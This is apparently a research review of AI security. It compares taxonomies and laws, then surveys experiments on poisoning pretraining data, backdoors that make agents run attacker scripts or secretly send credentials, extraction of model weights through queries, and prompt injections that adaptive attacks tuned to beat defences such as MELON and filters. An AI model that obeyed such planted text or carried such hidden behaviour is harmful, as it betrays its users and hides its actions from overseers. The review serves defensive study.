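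The merger makes sense for a builder because copying a model through its answers usually takes many requests, so a request limit that keeps the bill down will also slow the copying. Vassilev and colleagues warn, however, that determined attackers with enough money can get round such limits. The entry also combines losses that fall on different companies. The firm pays if somebody floods the email assistant with requests, but the developer of the rented model bears the loss if somebody clones it, and the firm may never notice.

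Query limits can't stop a thief from copying the weights from a server, because copying them doesn't require querying the model. The 2025 entry addresses this mainly by recommending one control, strict limits on access to model repositories and training environments.

The NIST taxonomy has a different gap. Its index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, although its chart of attacks on generative systems also includes extraction, and its section on direct prompting describes researchers recovering part of a commercial language model from its answers. Both NIST and OWASP thus classify this kind of theft by the attacker's method, sending queries, so a developer who wants to know how to protect the weights has to look under headings about other topics.

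### Sorting by component or by user

The seven-layer model in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* partly addresses this problem by sorting attacks according to the component they target. According to the survey, sorting by type of attack groups together attacks that need different fixes. For example, an input that an attacker has computed from the model's internal workings and a poisoned document in an agent's memory may both count as "adversarial inputs", but builders have to deal with the first in the model and the second in the memory store. From the bottom up, the layers are the model, the agent's reasoning and planning, its memory, its tools, its interactions with other agents, the outside suppliers of its parts, and the rules for overseeing it.

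Model security corresponds fairly well to the bottom layer, the model layer, where the survey puts backdoors. Prompt security has no layer of its own. The survey puts jailbreaks in the model layer too, and prompt injection mostly in the tool layer. It traces every attack it found in the tool layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent treats text from a tool as if it came from somebody entitled to give orders. This is the confused deputy again, and it suggests that prompt injection, which many authors regard as the central problem of prompt security, looks like a problem of agent security when classified by component.

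The survey also sorts attacks by how long they take to take effect. Some work within one call to the model, some within a session, and some across sessions through memory. The fourth class includes attacks that sit in the weights or training data until a trigger appears. The four classes and seven layers form a grid of 28 cells, across which the survey distributes 116 papers. Seven cells contain no published defence, and three of those have documented attacks. No benchmark in the survey tests attacks that work across sessions or sit in the weights.

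These counts are rough. One person did all the sorting, and according to the survey, any cell could be off by one. With 144 placements in 28 cells, the average is only about five, so a single different judgement could fill an empty cell. The time axis is still useful to the firm because it separates a hidden instruction in today's email from one that entered the assistant's memory last month. The two may have the same wording, but only the one in memory will still be there after the firm deletes the email.

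Another NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, sorts by who is using the system and for what. It proposes overlays, which are adapted sets of controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53. There are separate overlays for organisations that use a generative assistant, a predictive system, a single agent or several agents together, and one more for developers. An organisation can tell which overlay it needs from the titles alone, which isn't possible with most of the other schemes. Prompt security again has no overlay of its own and would presumably be covered by those for assistants and agents.

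The overlays are far from finished. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems in January 2026, but by October 20 it had listed no draft for assistants or agents. That day it renamed the project, which had been about "securing AI systems", because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

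### What European law covers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must make it resilient against outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

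That list is mostly about model security. Inputs designed to make a model err could include prompt injection, although the Act's wording comes from older research on fooling classifiers. The article doesn't mention tools or credentials, but its general duty is broad enough to cover them. It also doesn't require a guarantee. If the bank's loan model decided on loans to individuals, it would be high-risk, and its provider would need appropriate measures against backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no efficient test is guaranteed to find one, so no provider could meet an absolute duty to find every backdoor.

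Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model itself and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble connects this requirement to model theft, accidental leaks and the securing of weights. The law therefore covers model theft fairly clearly, at least for the largest developers, although OWASP's list has no separate heading for it. Neither article sets specific limits on an agent's access, such as how many customer files an email assistant's access token may open.

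*The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, governs products rather than how a firm deploys an agent. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of products with digital parts have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Penalties reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The rest of the law applies from December 2027.

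This is because the duty falls on the manufacturer and starts from a flaw in the product. Suppose the email assistant has a bug that lets any sender use the firm's access token. If attackers exploit the bug, the builder must report it and can send every customer a patch. But if the assistant works as designed and the firm has given it a token that opens every file, the builder has nothing to patch. The overly broad access that OWASP calls Excessive Agency often arises this way. The law will have some indirect effect on it from December 2027, when products must come with secure default settings, but a firm can still change those settings.

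### One planted document under every scheme

Suppose the firm's assistant searches a knowledge base of price lists, procedures and letters from suppliers before it replies. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts the passages closest in meaning to the customer's question into the context window. An attacker who can upload files to the suppliers' folder adds a page about refunds that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's file to an outside address. When a customer asks about a refund three weeks later, the assistant retrieves the page and sends the file.

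The table applies each scheme's rule to this case. It relies on the titles of the unfinished overlays and on the duties the laws create.

| Scheme | Where the document belongs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, under "knowledge base poisoning" | No assigned party; the suggested defences involve the developer and the application's designer |
| LLM list | Prompt Injection, and also Data and Model Poisoning | The builder |
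| Agentic list | Memory and Context Poisoning, leading to Agent Goal Hijack | The agent's builder and deployer |
| ATLAS | RAG poisoning, then prompt injection, then exfiltration | No assigned party |
| Seven-layer model | The memory layer, as an attack across sessions | Whoever designs the memory store |
| NIST overlays | Single agent; assistant if it can't send mail | The organisation using the system |
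| AI Act, Article 15 | An attempt to alter the system's outputs, if the system is high-risk | The system's provider |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Outside its scope, since the model is intact | Nobody |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product vulnerability, if a flaw in the product made the attack possible | The manufacturer |

The largest disagreement is about the word "poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues also use it for a planted document, but they put that attack under indirect prompt injection and keep their supply-chain section for training data and models. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* treats tampering with data for embeddings as the same risk as tampering with training data. According to Respan, the 2026 edition extends this to data that a model retrieves. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, part of a separate guide, describes retrieved documents as an exception to the rule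 that training data is present only during development.

The wider use of "poisoning" makes sense for prevention. The 2025 entry recommends that builders track where data comes from and vet suppliers. Either measure could have kept the refund page out, just as it might keep a bad example out of a training set. Repair is different because the refund page, unlike a backdoor, never changed the weights. The firm can delete the page, clear any copies from the assistant's memory, and stop suppliers from uploading unchecked files. A firm that took "poisoning" to mean damage to the model might ask the model's developer for a repair that wouldn't remove the page.

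The schemes also differ on who should act, partly because the developer, the builder and the firm could each have stopped the attack. Only the firm can remove the page from its own folder, but neither of the two AI Act articles places a duty on it as a deployer, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover how the firm set up the folder.

The Cyber Resilience Act might still apply to the assistant's manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to report a flaw if the assistant's software ignored the folder's access settings, but probably not if the firm had left the folder open. It is less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions counts as a flaw in one product, since comparable products share it.

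The attack is harder to classify if the attacker leaves out the hidden instruction and writes a plausible page with a false bank account for customers' payments. When a customer asks how to pay, the assistant copies the account number into its reply. It has followed its instructions, used only the access it was meant to have and written only to the customer who asked. A filter for hidden instructions would find none, and a list of approved recipients would let the reply through.

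This version still fits knowledge base poisoning as defined by Vassilev and colleagues, whose description covers any planted text that produces the attacker's chosen answer to particular questions. In OWASP's LLM list, Prompt Injection fits less well than before, and Data and Model Poisoning fits better. Misinformation also applies, since that entry covers wrong answers that somebody acts on. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses would apply too if the attacker had worded the page so that its embedding lay unusually close to those of questions about payment.

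The false page has no obvious place in the division into model, prompt and agent security. The weights are sound, nobody has overridden or extracted the instructions, and the agent has no more access than its task needs. Prompt security comes closest, because the page does harm through the context window and the fix is to change what goes into it. But the page fits there only if prompt security covers everything the model reads, including facts, and most prompt security defences are designed to detect commands. To catch this page, the firm would have to check the account number against a source that suppliers cannot edit.

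## Experiments on models: poisoning and theft

Unlike the false payment page, poisoned training data changes the model's weights. In October 2025, a joint study by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attack's success depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

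### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the largest model's training data had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

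Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

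Gibberish is convenient to test because it shows up in a model straight after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Many harmful backdoors show up only after the developer has trained the model further, for example to write code or use tools. Souly and colleagues didn't do that later training, so their results don't show that even the gibberish backdoor would reach a finished product. In another test, they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

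They did test a harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. However, an attacker at this stage has to get access to a much smaller and usually private dataset, perhaps by working for a contractor that supplies it.

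The figure of 250 also applies to only one behaviour. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), between 20 and 50 fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model answer "Sure" to almost every request containing the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 training runs and never taught a model to make a hidden tool call with fewer than 750 examples, even when those examples were almost half of the data. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore seems to stay about the same as the clean data grows, but it varies greatly with the behaviour the attacker wants.

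Clean data can even help the attacker. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in the SilentCall runs, the model often made the malicious call without the trigger, which would expose the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found small sets of poisoned examples that failed to teach a model a reliable backdoor on their own but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model learned from the clean examples which feature of the poisoned ones was the trigger. A developer who checks training examples one at a time can miss this, because the effect comes from the combination.

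### From gibberish to harmful commands

In its account of the 2025 study, Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer can inspect the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting particular documents into the training data, not writing 250 documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They inserted text into the comment sections of stored web pages, to avoid harming live sites, and ran the pages through software of the kind that developers use to prepare training data. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent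 of those passed the filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Automated commenting makes this feasible. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary language.

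The same researchers poisoned small models so that they favoured one of two rival companies, then trained them on clean conversations. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. Three of the four attacks survived later training, while the fourth, a jailbreak, survived less well.

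Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the kind of harmful backdoor that the 2025 study had left as an open question. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change that script at any time.

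The poisoned documents were of two kinds. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and stated as a fact the rule linking the trigger to the command. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts after learning from the second kind, against 3.2 per cent after the first. Such a path can turn up in the user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to send the agent anything. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones.

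In the 92.7 per cent figure, a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 tries, so the average rate per try could be as low as about 8 per cent. The attack also used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters, success fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent when the researchers cut the number of documents to 2,500, which is still ten times as many as in the 2025 study. They ran that smaller test only once. The experiment shows that a backdoor that runs malicious commands can survive an otherwise clean training process, but not that 250 documents would be enough to plant one.

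The effect of poisoning on much larger models is also unclear. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The results may differ because one team planted a rule with a trigger and the other planted a general preference. None of these models is nearly as large as the leading commercial ones.

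### Copying part of a model through its answers

Model extraction needs no access to the training data. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of weights from commercial models by asking them questions. The attack depends on how a model turns its internal state into a choice of token. For a prompt p, the model computes a list of h numbers, g(p), called the hidden state, and h is the model's width. It then multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

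z = W g(p)

W has one row for each token and only h columns. Llama 7B, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a width h of 4,096. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 columns, so the scores can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways.

Suppose a tiny model had a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Every answer would come with five scores, and each set of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns. Once an attacker had seen two sets that weren't multiples of each other, every later set would be a combination of those two. The attacker could then conclude from the scores alone that the width is two.

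With a real model, the attacker sends many random prompts and counts how many independent lists of scores come back. The researchers tested this method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, and the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's width. Because computers round numbers, the researchers looked for the point where additional directions shrink almost to nothing. The same lists also reveal W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h table, so the attacker learns the last layer but not the coordinates that the rest of the model uses.

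Commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the probabilities of tokens they chose. The researchers used this to bring different tokens into the top five, then reconstructed the full list of scores by comparing each token with a fixed reference token.

Researchers found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths cost $1 and $2, and recovering the last layers cost $4 and $12. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200. The researchers estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths.

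OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defenses, such as refusing requests that both adjust tokens' probabilities and ask to see probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Nobody had to retrain a model, because the leak came from options the service gave its customers. Some customers had legitimate uses for those options.

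The theft was also small, because the last layer of a model like Llama 7B holds only about 2 per cent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers. Someone who wants a working imitation can instead train another model on the target's answers, which is called distillation.

### Stealing the weights themselves

A thief who copies the weights from a server gets the whole model. Researchers can't easily run this as an experiment, so the main source is a threat analysis, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, a US research organisation. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

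The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of them. At level 1, a developer can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to hold against organised cybercriminals or hostile insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The levels are based on expert judgement about what attackers can do, so they include no success rates to compare with those from the poisoning experiments.

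Outsiders cannot easily tell where the leading developers fall on this scale. The FAR.AI speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, and expects developers to increasingly confine them to data centres. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns level 5, the top level, into requirements for data centres, came out only in 2026.

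Securing the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train a good model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for this knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of it is in people's heads, where a guarded server can't protect it, and someone could pass on an important idea in a short conversation.

### Looking for backdoors in a downloaded model

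Developers of open models publish the weights, so the people who download them worry about tampering instead of theft. The theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out a test that detects every backdoor, but several scanners can find simpler ones.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three features of poisoned models. These models tend to reproduce fragments of the text used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. The trigger pulls the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and an incomplete trigger often works too. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how well they fit these features.

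*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

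The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger, which is less likely if the trigger is a topic rather than a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor.

Other methods look at how fine-tuning changed the weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of the changes and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, along with 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If one in every 1,000 models in a public repository had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 of them at that rate would flag about 22 clean models and probably the backdoored one, and somebody would have to investigate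 them all.

The backdoor in that experiment redirected links to a different web address. When the researchers told the reviewing model that the redirection was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A reviewer who trusts the uploader's description of a model could make the same mistake.

Error rates can also depend on how a clean model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that caught every backdoor tested but also flagged two of six clean models when training had changed their weights in smaller steps than usual. A correction removed both false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner that labelled clean models suspicious in an initial test on eight models.

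A firm that rents its model cannot use any of these methods, because it has no access to the weights and can only query the model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the better of two querying methods found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of attempts. In one of the six backdoored models, neither method found anything.

### A backdoor that defeats prompt defences

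Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) combined poisoning with prompt injection in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 100,000 examples, 2 per cent of them poisoned. Each poisoned example contained two harmless instructions, one of them between two copies of a trigger phrase, and trained the model to follow only that one. The model would later obey any instruction between the triggers, so the attacker didn't need to decide in advance what it should do.

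The researchers then gave the models two kinds of defensive training, StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to follow the instruction in the builder's part of the prompt and ignore any in the part that holds data. They tested whether hidden text could make the models output a phishing address (a link to a fraudulent site). The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B model.

| Attack on Qwen2-7B | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
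|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injection combining several tricks | 100% | 25.2% | 0% |
| Injection using the backdoor | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

The results for the other two models were similar, but the backdoor didn't always overcome the defences. When the task was to insert an advertisement, SecAlign cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B to 50 per cent. On Qwen2-7B, a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent worked about as well as 2 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, or about 100 examples, the attack succeeded around 70 per cent of the time without a defence and around 7 per cent of the time with StruQ.

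Some poisoning makes ordinary prompt injections work better. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Mu and colleagues (2024) poisoned a small part of the data developers use to make models helpful and safe. The five models they tested became much more vulnerable to a wide range of prompt injections.

The builder of the email assistant could easily mistake such an attack for an ordinary prompt injection. Suppose the builder downloads a model with this backdoor, gives it SecAlign training and tests it with known injections, almost all of which fail. An attacker then sends an email with an instruction between two triggers, and the assistant obeys. Because the attack looks like an ordinary injection in the firm's records, the builder might respond with more training against injections, which usually left the backdoor working in the experiment.

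Removing the backdoor is difficult even for a builder who knows about it. Chen and colleagues tried replacing part of each poisoned model's weights with those of the clean original and then training on clean examples. On Llama3-8B, this eliminated the phishing attack, but the advertisement attack still worked half the time, and more than 90 per cent of the time on the other two models. Switching to a model from another source would be more reliable.

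### Who can see the attack and who can repair it

*SilentCall* shows how much a defender's chance of detecting an attack depends on their position. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to work correctly until the date given in its context was in 2026. After that, it made the right tool call and a second one that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. It did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, and in the main test its replies to the user never mentioned the second call. A builder who tested the agent in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong, and standard benchmarks didn't distinguish it from a clean version.

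Three methods did detect it. A public model repository could train a clean model by the same recipe and compare the weights. Anyone with the weights could make the model choose its words more randomly, which sometimes brought out the malicious call without the trigger. A firm that only ran the agent could check every tool call before carrying it out. The researchers' monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls were copies of the same upload, so this result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others.

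The developer has the first chance to notice poison, because it can screen the documents before training. A builder has another chance when choosing a model, but the firm may see nothing until the agent acts. The firm can then block the action at once, but the backdoor stays in the model. The developer could retrain the model without the poison, but may never hear about the failed attack. With extraction, the developer sees the suspicious queries and can stop the leak, and the firm has no part in either.

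Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring what an agent does, since nobody can guarantee clean training data. This agent security measure would stop many backdoored models from doing harm, even though a backdoor is a model security fault. It works less well if the backdoor acts through something the agent normally does. For example, the email assistant could give a false bank account number in a reply it is allowed to send.

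## Experiments on prompts: injected and leaked instructions

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SecAlign training stopped every ordinary injection against Qwen2-7B, but those injections were a standard combination of known tricks and were not designed to beat SecAlign. Many experiments on prompt security have the same limitation. When researchers let an attacker revise the attack text after each failure, defences that had looked almost perfect mostly stopped working.

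### From a demonstration to a benchmark

Indirect injection became a research topic in early 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They planted instructions in material that a language model would read while working for someone other than the attacker. Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not provide a way to compare models or defences.

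*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such comparisons. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging program Slack) and gives the agent tools to use in them. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send the calendar to an outside server. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where untrusted text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

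When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world, for instance whether an email was sent or money was transferred, so no language model has to judge the result. The benchmark scores the two tasks separately. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent completed the injection task, and "utility under attack" is the share in which it completed the user's task. An agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary request, because an agent that can't send the calendar even when its own user asks would otherwise look secure.

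### The rise from 11 to 81 per cent

AgentDojo came with a fixed set of attack texts, and a developer can train a model to resist those without making it resist others. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how much this matters (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*). The agent it tested ran Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

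Staff from the institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks using a random selection of user tasks from the office workspace, then tested them on other tasks from the same workspace. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The model and the simulated workspace stayed the same, so the difference came from the wording of the attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the staff had not used to develop them.

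CAISI looked at five injection tasks, from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, 57 per cent of single attempts succeeded, though the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, but it completed the theft of the files much less often.

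After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, the figure would have been

1 − 0.43²⁵,

which is almost exactly 100 per cent. The real figure is lower because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. An attacker with one particular goal might therefore fail 25 times in a row, while an attacker who can choose among several goals would probably find one that works.

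### Ranking, marking and filtering

Builders and developers have three main ways to defend a prompt. The first is to train the model to rank instructions by source. A developer writes examples in which the builder's part of the prompt contains one instruction, such as to translate some data, and the data contains another. Training rewards the model for translating the second instruction and penalises it for obeying it. After many such examples, the model should give less weight to commands in the data, including ones it has not seen before. StruQ and SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues used, work roughly like this.

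Marking text in the prompt requires no training. Spotlighting, one such method, uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text and tells the model which to follow. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction the model reads is legitimate. Both take few resources, and a builder who only rents a model can use them.

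A filter is a separate program, usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It checks documents before the main model reads them, or checks the main model's answers, and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The builder has to choose how strict to make it, because a filter that stops malicious instructions worded like routine office messages will also block much legitimate office text.

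Some newer defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent twice on the same outside text, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If both runs produce the same tool call, the outside text must have prompted it, so MELON treats it as an injection. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably changed what the model was doing.

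### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences. They argue that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power, as cryptographers have long done with ciphers.

The researchers used several kinds of adaptive attack, all built on the same loop. In the search attack, a language model proposes new versions of the malicious text. The researchers run each version against the defended system, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10 on how close it came to succeeding. The first model then receives the best versions with a record of what happened, and proposes improvements. Another attack uses reinforcement learning to adjust the attacking model's weights so that it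 gets better at writing successful texts. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents for $20,000 in prizes.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the researchers measured rates as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the originally reported rate against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, was 2 per cent. The table shows the results of the automated adaptive attacks.

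| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking text or repeating the request | Over 95% each |
| RPO | A system prompt tuned to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
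| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The successful texts were often dull. One that got past the Protect AI filter was a note saying that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. One that defeated Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a validation step that the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help here because the agent is still trying to carry out that request. Against MELON, the search found a text telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions, so the malicious call appeared in the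 first run but not in the second.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model output a chosen phrase, whereas an attack in AgentDojo had to make it take an action. The attack on the filters also used the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which a stranger writing to the email assistant would not have. Such an attacker would have to practise on a copy of the filter or learn from far less feedback. The filters may do better in real use than the table suggests, and the researchers still recommend using them against unsophisticated attacks.

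They also found that people did better than the automated search. On a selection of the same cases, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the competitors together succeeded on all of them. A case counted if just one of the hundreds of competitors succeeded, so the comparison favours them. But a popular product also has many attackers, and each can copy what worked for others.

### Rates for recent models

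These results are more than a year old, and developers have made their newer models much harder to deceive. A single percentage for a model means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. The table gives some published rates for Anthropic's models. They come from system cards, the safety documents released with a model, and from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported by VentureBeat and in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

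| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, the same with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
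| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the success rate would have been about 38 per cent after ten tries and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred was 63 per cent, which suggests that some cases resisted nearly every attack, as in CAISI's experiment. The setting also makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding environment, but an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded when the same model was operating a computer through its screen. A firm that runs an email assistant can't tell from either result how well the model would resist instructions injected into its mail.

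The later models are clearly better. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in any of 129 scenarios. That result is impressive, but it covers only those scenarios, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked fairly secure until someone wrote new attacks for it.

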